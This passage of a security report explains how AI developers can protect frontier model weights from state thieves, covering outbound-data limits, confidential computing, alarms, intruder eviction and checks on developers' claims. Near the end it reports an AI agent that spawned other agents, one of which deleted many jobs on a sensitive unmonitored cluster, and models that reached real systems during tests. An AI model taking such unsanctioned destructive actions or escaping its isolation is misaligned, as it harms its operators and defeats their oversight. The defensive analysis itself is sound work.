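Delaying changes helps against an intruder who already controls several devices. Without a delay, the intruder could propose a malicious change from one laptop and approve it from another overnight. The 24-hour wait at SL4 gives other employees time to see the change and block it. The wait also holds up urgent repairs, but if emergencies are exempt, an intruder could claim an emergency to avoid the wait.

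### How long it takes to copy a model

The defender has more time to stop a theft when the weights are larger or the connection is slower. Sending two terabytes (16 trillion bits) at 1 gigabit a second takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time after tenfold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
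| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 1.9 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 18.5 days |
| 25 kilobits a second | 20 years | 2 years |

An ordinary office connection is fast enough to complete the theft before the next working day. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) found that compression could cut the time a thief needs from months to days. RAND had already advised developers to assume that the useful size of a model is at most a tenth of the size of its files. One reason is that many models consist of several specialised sub-networks, and a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities.

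A limit on outgoing data should therefore be low enough that sending even the compressed copy takes longer than an intrusion is likely to go unnoticed. Mandiant's median for how long espionage intrusions go unnoticed is 122 days. Sending 200 gigabytes takes at least that long if the connection is limited to about 150 kilobits a second. The BRICKSTORM intrusions lasted 393 days on average, which would require a limit of about 47 kilobits a second.

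RAND's SL4 benchmark is stricter than either. Its example limit is 5 percent of the weights' size a year. For a 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25 kilobits a second (the last row of the table). If the developer uses the compressed size, as RAND advises, the limit drops to 2.5 kilobits a second.

The limit has to cover all connections together, since a thief could otherwise use many accounts or servers at once. It also has to be built into hardware, for example with a cable that cannot carry more data. An intruder who has taken over an administrator's account can change a software setting, but to get around a hardware limit they would have to enter the building or persuade someone inside to change the equipment.

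A developer can test the limit before an attack. At SL4, software inside the protected area constantly tries to copy itself and reach an internet address, while a human team looks for less obvious ways out. If either succeeds, the developer has found a connection it did not know about.

### Can a commercial service live with such limits?

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about limits on outgoing data. Some called them incredibly useful and thought developers could introduce them without seriously restricting legitimate use. Others thought the limits would be ineffective and were certain to severely harm legitimate use.

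A training cluster has little reason to send out large amounts of data, so a low limit on outbound data mostly affects people who want to move checkpoints. A public service, however, has to send answers to its customers. If a token takes up about four bytes, a limit of 25 kilobits a second allows roughly 800 tokens a second. That is enough for 16 customers who each read 50 tokens a second, but a popular service has millions of customers.

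*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that a developer can set a stricter limit for the same number of customers by compressing its answers, because text is easier to compress than model weights. Tenfold compression would still allow only 160 customers in the example. The paper also suggests a more radical arrangement, in which a weaker model writes the text that customers see and the most capable model only answers very short questions from the weaker one. It is uncertain how well this would work for a large commercial service.

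For public services, the sceptics therefore seem right about limits as low as SL4's, at least with present methods. A higher limit can still help by making theft slower and easier to notice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining such limits with identity checks on privileged users and rapid withdrawal of access. It also recommends requiring every message that leaves a model's server to match an incoming request. This prevents a program on the server from sending data out on its own, but an intruder with customer accounts could still send requests and hide data in the answers.

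Anthropic has introduced what it calls preliminary limits of this kind. It expects eventually to make them low enough that even a thief who had broken into much of the company would find it very hard to remove the weights before somebody noticed. It also reports that the work forced it to find out how data leaves its systems, which is useful even if the limits are not low.

None of these limits would do much to protect a small model with dangerous capabilities, or research know-how.

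### Keeping the weights encrypted during use

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but a processor has to decrypt them to run the model. An intruder with an administrator account on the machine may then be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the model in a protected area of the processor that blocks access by the rest of the machine and its administrator.

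The hardware signs a statement identifying the code running in the protected area. The key store checks the statement and releases the decryption key only if the developer has approved that code. An attacker with a stolen administrator account can then stop the machine but cannot read the weights.

RAND sets three conditions for relying on this at SL4. The hardware must resist physical attacks, the key that encrypts the weights must never exist outside the protected area, and that area must run only code that is signed, audited and unable to output anything except the model's answers. Accounts that can get code signed are therefore also sensitive and belong in the inventory, because they can give that code access to the weights.

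Unlike limits on outgoing data, confidential computing had overwhelming support among the experts RAND consulted, though in 2024 they did not consider it ready for production. Support has remained strong. In Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 specialists and leaders from industry, government and civil society helped to rank what the field should work on, and confidential computing came fourth in importance. (Some of the authors disclose commercial interests, but these mainly concern other recommendations, such as testing and auditing.)

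Confidential computing still has large gaps. Gekker and colleagues note that current efforts focus mainly on running finished models, although training involves equally sensitive material. Developers also lack good ways to manage keys at scale and to monitor a system whose memory they cannot inspect. Thiergart and colleagues add that some of the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the machine's main processor, and that manufacturers do not intend their products to withstand physical attacks. An intruder might also leak data by combining several approved operations. Developers can use confidential computing today to make a stolen administrator account less valuable, but it does not replace limits on outgoing data.

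### Stricter isolation at SL5

To protect weights from the most capable states, RAND recommends keeping them off any connected network, except where customers need the model. Several people have to review and approve each transfer out of the isolated network, and the storage device used for the transfer must be too small to hold a hundredth of the weights.

The monthly limit of 50 gigabytes looks generous. It allows 600 gigabytes a year, six times the SL4 limit for a 2-terabyte model. A thief who could use all of it would remove a 200-gigabyte compressed copy in four months, so the protection has to come from reviewing every transfer.

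For models that serve customers, RAND proposes a tamperproof device that holds the weights, runs or fine-tunes the model, and has no function for releasing the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. Gekker and colleagues ranked a tamperproof module for weights eighth and still describe it as something to design and build.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues divides the isolated network in two. Models that need the strictest protection stay in "weight enclaves", which run only tested and signed code and have a physical limit on outgoing data. Researchers, and AI systems that carry out experiments, work in the rest of the network, where they can test new code more freely. Someone who takes over a researcher's account could run code there but could not start an unapproved program inside a weight enclave.

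This would change daily work considerably. Researchers could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave, and the developer would have to move large files between enclaves on encrypted disks. The draft leaves open whether one model could still be trained at several sites. RAND's experts also disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would substantially harm productivity, collaboration and culture. They agreed more easily on which measures belong at each level than on which contribute most.

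### Why most alarms are false

None of these controls detects the theft of an account. A login with a valid credential looks normal, and an intruder who has watched the owner can work at the usual hours and open the usual files. Anomaly detection software compares each session with the account's past behaviour and raises an alarm when it differs, for example because of a new location, an unusually long connection or a large data transfer.

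Misuse is hard to detect because hostile sessions are so rare. A developer might have 600,000 sensitive sessions a month, one of them hostile. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless sessions would produce about 600 false alarms a month, so even if it never missed a hostile session, only one alarm in 601 would be genuine. At half an hour each, checking all the alarms would take about 300 hours, and analysts who have dismissed hundreds of false alarms may well dismiss the real one.

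A less sensitive detector would raise fewer alarms, but it would also miss more intruders. Requiring two unusual signs at once also reduces false alarms, but by less when the signs have a common cause, as they often do. If each sign appears in 0.1 percent of harmless sessions, independently of the other, both appear in less than one harmless session a month. But a researcher who travels to a conference with a new laptop will produce an unfamiliar location and an unfamiliar device together.

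Slow theft is especially hard to detect. Linwei Ding's first series of uploads from Google averaged only about three files a day. An alarm set at 1 gigabyte a day would not go off for someone who takes 500 megabytes a day, which adds up to more than 180 gigabytes in a year. A detector should therefore also total what each account has taken over months and what all accounts together have taken in one day.

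### Narrower permissions and decoys

The most effective way to reduce false alarms is to reduce the number of sensitive sessions. If the developer gives most jobs an account that cannot reach the weights, leaving only 6,000 sessions a month that can, the same detector raises six false alarms. One alarm in seven is then genuine, and an analyst can spend hours on each. In the invented example, the change that took 260 engineers out of the inventory would also mean that analysts no longer have to watch those engineers' sessions.

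Narrower permissions also make unusual behaviour easier to define. If an account exists only to copy checkpoints from one folder to another each night, anything else it does is suspicious. RAND's SL4 benchmark takes this approach to all communication with the protected machines. Every exchange must match one of a few known uses, and staff investigate any that does not. RAND doubts that a developer could do this for its whole network. The logs also go to a separate system over a one-way connection, so an intruder cannot delete them.

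A decoy credential is a key or password that looks valid but that no employee or program has any reason to use. The developer might leave one in a code repository, or put a fake copy of the weights on a server. Almost any use of either decoy deserves an investigation, because there are no legitimate sessions to confuse with hostile ones. The few false alarms come mostly from curious employees and the developer's own scanning software.

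An intruder may never touch a decoy, so a lack of alarms is not evidence that nobody has broken in. Most employees should not know where the decoys are, because an insider who knows can avoid them. Many of the experts RAND consulted believed such traps to be ineffective, though RAND still includes them from SL3, and Anthropic uses them. They make sense as an addition to other defenses because they are cheap and their alarms are much more reliable than those from anomaly detection.

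### Removing an intruder

A security team that has confirmed an intrusion is right to close the stolen account at once if the intruder has no others. If the intruder does have others, closing the account reveals that the team has noticed the intrusion, and the intruder can switch to an account the team does not know about.

The team therefore begins by tracing which accounts the intruder used, which machines and messages those accounts could reach, and what credentials the intruder could have found there. It should discuss the investigation outside the company's normal email and chat, which the intruder may be reading. Midnight Blizzard, for example, read the email of Microsoft's security staff.

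Investigating before cutting off an intruder is dangerous if the weights are leaving in the meantime. In one week, a thief could take 756 gigabytes at 10 megabits a second, but less than 2 gigabytes at SL4's limit of 25 kilobits a second. A developer with a strict limit on outgoing data has time to investigate first, but one without it should cut the connection from the weights immediately, even though this alerts the intruder.

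The team secures the identity provider next, because it issues the new credentials. If the intruder still controls an administrator account there, they may have every reset password within minutes. The team uses machines it knows to be clean to remove administrators it cannot account for, check the list of registered security keys, and replace any signing key the intruder could have copied.

Then the team ends all sessions and cancels their refresh tokens, because changing a password does not always do this. It replaces keys immediately afterwards, since an intruder with a working key can start a new session as soon as the old one ends. It begins with the keys that can create other credentials. Replacing every key matters as much as replacing them quickly. If a developer has 2,000 stored keys and replaces 99 percent of them, 20 old keys still work.

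Finally, the team looks for anything the intruder created or changed, such as accounts, forwarding rules, scheduled jobs, code, and applications like those Midnight Blizzard set up at Microsoft. At an AI developer, the search should include the models. Gekker and colleagues mention pausing fine-tuning and returning to a checkpoint known to be safe.

These steps interrupt work. Stopping a cluster of 20,000 processors for 12 hours, at $2 an hour each, would cost $480,000. An analyst who discovers an intrusion at night may hesitate to order that. Gekker and colleagues recommend deciding in advance who has the authority to take these steps, and practising with simulated incidents such as the theft of a model.

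Several signs suggest that an eviction came too early or was incomplete.

| Sign | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The activity resumes through an account nobody had suspected | The team acted before it knew the full extent |
| The intruder goes quiet just before the planned eviction | The intruder noticed the investigation or read about it |
| A key from before the eviction still works | The team missed it |
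| A session appears without a login | The intruder kept a token or can forge new ones |
| A new administrator or application appears that nobody requested | The intruder still has access to the identity provider |

Failed logins with cancelled keys are more ambiguous. They show that someone still has the old keys and wants to get back in, but also that those keys no longer work. The team should keep recording these attempts, because once every legitimate program has stopped using a cancelled key, any further attempt to use it suggests an intruder. A new wave of phishing can also mean that an attacker has lost access and is trying to return, as it did when Storm-0558 could no longer use its forged tokens.

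A month without suspicious activity after the eviction is weak evidence that the intruder is gone. Mandiant's median dwell time for espionage is 122 days, so the team should watch the affected accounts closely for longer than 122 days.

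## Judging whether a developer is protected against a state

No leading AI developer has publicly confirmed that someone broke in and copied a frontier model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international panel's review of the evidence, found no documented case up to December 2025, and none has been confirmed since. This is only weak evidence that the defences work, because a state would try to keep such a theft secret and the victim might never notice it. For example, someone who initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model, and expects one such theft in ten to become public, should lower that estimate only to about 28 percent because no case is public.

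### Leaks, break-ins and unconfirmed reports

Neither of the two leaks that RAND counts, from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024, involved an intruder. Meta sent the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week a copy was circulating online. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer that had early access. These cases show that a developer has to trust the staff of every organisation that receives its weights, but they don't show how well Meta or Mistral could have kept out a thief.

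In early 2023, an intruder read OpenAI employees' discussions of the company's technology in an internal forum. According to The New York Times, which reported the break-in in July 2024, the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but not the public, and it believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The case is good evidence that know-how can leak through a company's internal discussions and that outsiders may not hear of a break-in for more than a year, but it is not evidence of a state operation or a theft of weights.

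Staff discussions may still be a weak point. The newsletter *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that security testers got into Anthropic's Slack, the chat service its employees use for much of their work, by exploiting flaws in other companies' products. This is one commentator's brief account, and it describes a test rather than a real attack.

The most alarming report is also the hardest to check. TIME describes a 2025 study in which Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, says it learned of an attack on a top US technology company's AI data centre from conversations with national security officials and data-centre operators. The attackers reportedly stole intellectual property, but the account doesn't identify the company, the date or the attackers, and it is unclear whether they took weights. An assessor has reason to ask every developer about such an incident, but can't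 count this one as a theft of weights or use it to estimate how often thefts happen.

The same study cites a former OpenAI researcher who described two weaknesses that would have let a state steal weights. Someone had reported one of them in OpenAI's internal chat, but it remained unaddressed for months. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated.

A case from April 2026 is better documented but less serious. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's report, explains that contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key. They used it to query several models, including Mythos Preview, for roughly two weeks, but did not access the weights. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it had gone unnoticed for nearly all of those two weeks.

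### The Financial Times report

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. ynet notes that the report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

Brianna Rosen, who has studied the two companies' security, went slightly further, telling Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Rosen is a former White House National Security Council official who now directs research at an AI policy think tank, according to the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. Her view carries some weight because she spoke under her own name, but it may not be independent confirmation,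 since she may have relied on the same assessments as the two unnamed sources.

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". This view about policy doesn't help establish which level either company has reached.

Neither company immediately answered Reuters. In replies reported by Protothema, Anthropic said defending against advanced state-backed threats needed more investment and called it a matter of national security. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. ynet reports that Anthropic also said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and tightened the rules for computers used in development. Neither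 company disputed the rating in these replies, but companies seldom discuss such details, so their silence does little to confirm it.

The rating is hard to interpret even if it is accurate. The published accounts omit who made the assessments, which of RAND's five environments they covered, and which measures were missing. A company could be "just below" SL3 because it had not finished some paperwork, or because one copy of its weights was outside the protected area, which might be enough for a thief to take the whole model.

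Stopping a state would take at least SL4, so the difference between SL3 and slightly below SL3 hardly matters when judging whether either company could do it.

### The attackers Anthropic excludes

The strongest public evidence about Anthropic comes from its own risk report, published on August 14, 2026, and covering the period to July 15. According to rud.is, Anthropic explains in an appendix that its protections for model weights are meant to stop cybercriminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who combine several software flaws that nobody else knows about. Anthropic says it cannot yet stop these attackers and that no other frontier developer can either.

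Anthropic's statement about its own defences is credible because a company has little to gain from admitting that a state could steal its most valuable asset. Its statement about its competitors is weaker evidence, because Anthropic cannot inspect their systems and looks better if none of them has done more.

Anthropic calls this standard ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. The name is easily confused with RAND's SL3, but SL3 is supposed to protect against insiders, while ASL-3 doesn't cover sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's 2025 policy defined these as anyone who had persistent access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. Because this definition depends on access rather than skill, it would include many of the people in an inventory of the kind described earlier, and possibly staff at the cloud companies that run the machines. Rosen's judgement that Anthropic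 falls short of SL3 is therefore plausible even if the company does everything it promises.

The exclusion of states also leaves open whether Anthropic expects to stop a state that uses only stolen credentials. A state that deceives a help desk or buys a stolen session token doesn't need an unknown software flaw. An assessor should ask Anthropic about this case because the answer would cover most of the routes in the earlier sections.

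The report lists ten controls:

- limits on outgoing data
- approval by two people for access to the weights
- a list of the only programs that may run
- hardware security keys
- authorisation of devices
- restrictions on where cloud storage may be
- a new login every hour for privileged cloud accounts
- division of the network into separate parts
- central monitoring that looks for unusual behaviour
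- rejection of privileged operations from unapproved locations

Most of these controls match measures that RAND or other security specialists recommend. But Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten in the public version, and rud.is notes that readers can't tell which six. Someone who picked three controls at random would have only a 1 in 30 chance of avoiding every hidden caveat. The public list therefore shows what kinds of defences exist, but not how complete they are. Anthropic has a good reason for the secrecy, since a published list of weaknesses would help attackers.

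Outside checks have been limited. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains rules for external review of its risk reports, but the trust that may request such a review had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). In one useful exception, a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring of AI systems inside the company and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

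### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI have promised

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's scale for its security recommendations. It recommends protection roughly in line with SL2 for models that could substantially help with certain weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for a model that greatly speeds up AI research, and SL4 for one that can fully automate a research team's work. Google DeepMind presents these levels as recommendations for the whole industry, because one company's security achieves less if others leave similar models poorly protected.

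OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires sufficient safeguards before a model with "High" capability is deployed, and also during development if the model has "Critical" capability. It describes types of security controls, such as access management and independent audits, but doesn't map them to RAND's levels. It therefore shows less directly than Google DeepMind's framework which class of attacker the company means to stop at each stage. Both companies decide for themselves when a model has reached a threshold.

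More is known about OpenAI's daily practice. According to a July 2025 Financial Times report based on sources at the company, as summarised by the Ukrainian news site Babel, OpenAI had moved much of its technology to offline systems, added fingerprint checks to some rooms, and blocked all internet connections except those it had specifically approved. It also divided research into "tents". Employees who worked on the o1 model had to check that a colleague belonged to the same tent before discussing the model in a shared office.

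These measures correspond to several of RAND's recommendations, but the list comes from the company's own people and doesn't mention exceptions. Nearly a year and a half later, the Financial Times still reported a rating at or below SL3. Both reports can be true, because a company can isolate some systems well and leave gaps around others. The December rating did not cover Google DeepMind, but that doesn't show its defences are better, and Google took 19 months to discover Linwei Ding's first uploads.

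### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects the weights of unreleased models against unauthorised transfer or modification by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a developer could comply by committing to modest protections and implementing them.

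SB 53 also requires developers to report certain incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If an intelligence service copied a model and quietly used it for research, the developer would probably never have to report it. A lack of reports under SB 53 is therefore very weak evidence that nobody has stolen weights.

The European Union's AI Act goes somewhat further, requiring adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure that runs them. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it must define which attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. Each company judges whether its models also need protection against states. The code lists specific measures, including a register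 of all devices and places that hold unreleased weights, which is the starting point of the inventory described earlier.

Signatories of the code have to report a serious security breach, including a theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days. This applies even if nobody is injured, so the AI Office may learn of cases that California would not, though the public may still not hear about them. The code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, on the reasonable ground that a thief would gain little by stealing it.

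Two members of the US Congress have proposed the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes it as largely a national version of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a similar New York law. It would permanently override state rules and put a new official in the Commerce Department in charge of enforcement. He considers much of the bill not very binding. If it passed in that form, developers would have to tell the government more about their security, but this would not necessarily bring any of them closer to SL4.

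### The dispute over SL4 and SL5

The main argument for making security much stronger soon is the lead time. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, points out that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while AI capabilities advance within months. A developer that waits until it has a model worth a major state operation will have to protect it with whatever it has already built. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the Gladstone study, told TIME that dozens of data centres could become "stranded assets" because nobody could upgrade them to the necessary level.

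Developers have strong reasons to protect their models, as advocates of light regulation argue, but those reasons reflect only the developers' own losses and not the harm a theft would do to others. Suppose, using invented figures, that a security programme lowers the chance of a theft by 10 percentage points, and that a theft would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion. The programme is worth $2.2 billion to society, but the developer has reason to spend only up to $200 million on it. Such a gap exists whenever outsiders bear part of the damage.

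Another argument for public money is that a company needs some things that only a government can provide. Rosen mentions specialised expertise and classified assessments of foreign threats. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems as the most important priority, ahead of every technical measure. They ranked information sharing second and joint investment by government and industry sixth. Anthropic reports that its ASL-3 standard proved feasible, but when it rewrote its safety policy in 2026, it argued that a single company might be unable to meet the higher levels. It cited RAND's judgement that protection against the most capable states was not yet possible.

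Some people take a middle position that prioritizes transparency. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the law require developers to disclose their safety tests and plans. Arnold considers this useful but insufficient, because publicly describing weak security does not keep anyone out. Disclosure can still help indirectly by giving governments and customers something specific to object to, as the August risk report did.

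#### Cost and delay

Opponents of a fast move to SL4 or SL5 make a serious point about the economic cost, which many supporters accept. Rosen told the Financial Times that the necessary isolation, supply-chain controls and limits on staff access would slow model improvement and have a real economic cost. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, estimated in May 2026 that the best openly available models were about four months behind the frontier. Anthropic's six-week training delay is about 35 percent of that lead.

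If the lead were all that mattered and a theft would wipe it out, the delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of a theft by at least 35 percentage points. For a lead of nine months, the figure would be 15 points. Both figures are too high, because the new defences also protect later models and because a thief gets the model without most of the developer's safeguards. The difference between them still shows why estimates of the lead matter so much to this dispute.

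Those estimates vary. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) cites an estimate by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, that the US leads China by six to nine months. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China may have excellent models it has not made public. If it does, the US lead is smaller than it looks and China has less to gain from theft.

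#### Catching up without theft

The most direct challenge to SL4 and SL5 is that rivals can catch up without stealing the weights, either by building on open models or by training their own model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, attributes part of China's rapid progress to distillation, according to Just Security. If a rival can get most of a model's abilities through an ordinary customer account, a developer that spends billions on isolating the weights seems to be defending against the wrong threat.

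Supporters of stronger security can reply that nobody knows how much distillation contributes. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* makes this point about the Chinese model Kimi K3, which may owe much of its performance to its developers' own skill. Developers are also making distillation harder. Anthropic shortens and paraphrases some of the reasoning that its Fable 5 model shows to customers. In the company's tests, models trained on the altered text improved less at programming and hacking, but the company says these defences are not yet highly robust.

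Distillation also requires access to the model's answers. The August report mentions an internal system called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has no plans to release it. To copy it, a rival would have to steal the weights or reach the model through an employee's account. Anthropic expects weight theft to become more attractive as it closes the easier routes. The argument from distillation is therefore stronger for models on public sale than for the unreleased ones that a state would probably want most.

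A shortage of chips makes stealing a model more tempting, because a stolen model is already trained. Transformer reports that Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000. Opponents of costly security can argue that a thief with so few chips could not serve a stolen model to many users or train a successor. But a few thousand chips might be enough for an intelligence service that wants the model for its own hacking or research.

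On balance, the case for SL4 is good for a developer's most capable unreleased models, as long as it keeps them at a few sites. The case is much weaker for older models with openly available equivalents, and strict limits on outgoing data would be unworkable for a popular public service. The sensible first step toward SL5 is to begin the parts that take years, such as secure buildings and special hardware, before they are needed. Anthropic's admission that it could not stop a sophisticated state attack is enough to support both conclusions without the Financial Times rating.

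AI may also weaken the lower levels in the meantime. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) concludes that the skill shown in an attack no longer reliably shows who is behind it, because AI lets individuals run campaigns that used to need a skilled team. In one case, criminals went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud in roughly three hours.

### Checking a developer's claims

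An assessor should first ask what a claim covers and what evidence supports it. A company that says "We are at SL3" could mean its finished weights, its training cluster or a single product, and it could be relying on an outside test or on its own opinion. No agreed method exists for such assessments, so two competent assessors might give the same company different ratings. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked developing a method seventh in importance, though some of the authors have a commercial interest in that recommendation.

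Written policies are the weakest evidence, because they describe what people are supposed to do. A complete export of the system's settings is better, and a realistic test that failed to get around the control is better still. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a configuration error in an outside company's test environment, which gave the models internet access they were not supposed to have. Anyone who had read the test plan would have concluded that the models were isolated. Mowshowitz counts 141,006 instances of the unintended access and notes that Anthropic found the problem only in a later review.

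Exceptions deserve the most attention because an intruder needs only one. In another incident from the August report, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed only because the jobs had disappeared. The company did not log this employee's use of AI, and its monitoring system did not cover them. According to rud.is, the system still does not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

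| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Exception to ask about |
|---|---|---|
| All staff use hardware keys | A list of every account with every login method it accepts, plus failed test logins with weaker methods | Lost-key recovery, contractors, emergency accounts, and service accounts that use stored keys |
| Very few people can reach the weights | An inventory that works backwards from every copy | Shared service accounts, identity administrators, cloud staff |
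| Only company devices can log in | A comparison of registered devices with purchase records | Who can register a new device (Midnight Blizzard has used AI to register its own at victims' organisations) |
| Two people must approve every copy | Logs that match each copy to two approvers, and a test in which one person tries alone | A help desk or administrator who controls both accounts |
| Limits on outgoing data would stop a theft | One yearly total for all connections, and a test in which a team tries to exceed it | Public servers, backups, compressed weights |
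| The systems are isolated | Repeated attempts from inside to reach the internet | Test environments run by other companies, temporary connections |
| We monitor all sensitive access | The share of sessions covered on each cluster, and how many test intrusions staff noticed | Employees and AI agents exempt from logging |
| We vet everyone with access | Records of in-person identity checks and regular reviews | Suppliers' employees, and staff who joined before the rule |
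| We contain incidents within hours | The time from the first misuse, not from its discovery | Misuse that an outsider reported |
| We have found no sign of theft | The age of the oldest logs and the scope of the last search | Suppliers' systems, untracked copies |

Checking a random sample of accounts is not enough to verify the first three claims. If three of the invented developer's 323 accounts that can reach the weights still accept a text-message code, an assessor who checks 60 at random has a 54 percent chance of missing all three. A program can check all 323 in minutes if the developer provides the full list, so a refusal to provide it, even under a confidentiality agreement, is a reason to doubt the claims.

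Even good answers in every row may not show that a developer can stop a state. A typical commercial test involves a handful of people for a few weeks, far less effort than an OC4 operation. To test a claim of SL4 properly, a developer would probably need a government willing to attack its systems in earnest and tell it how the attack succeeded.
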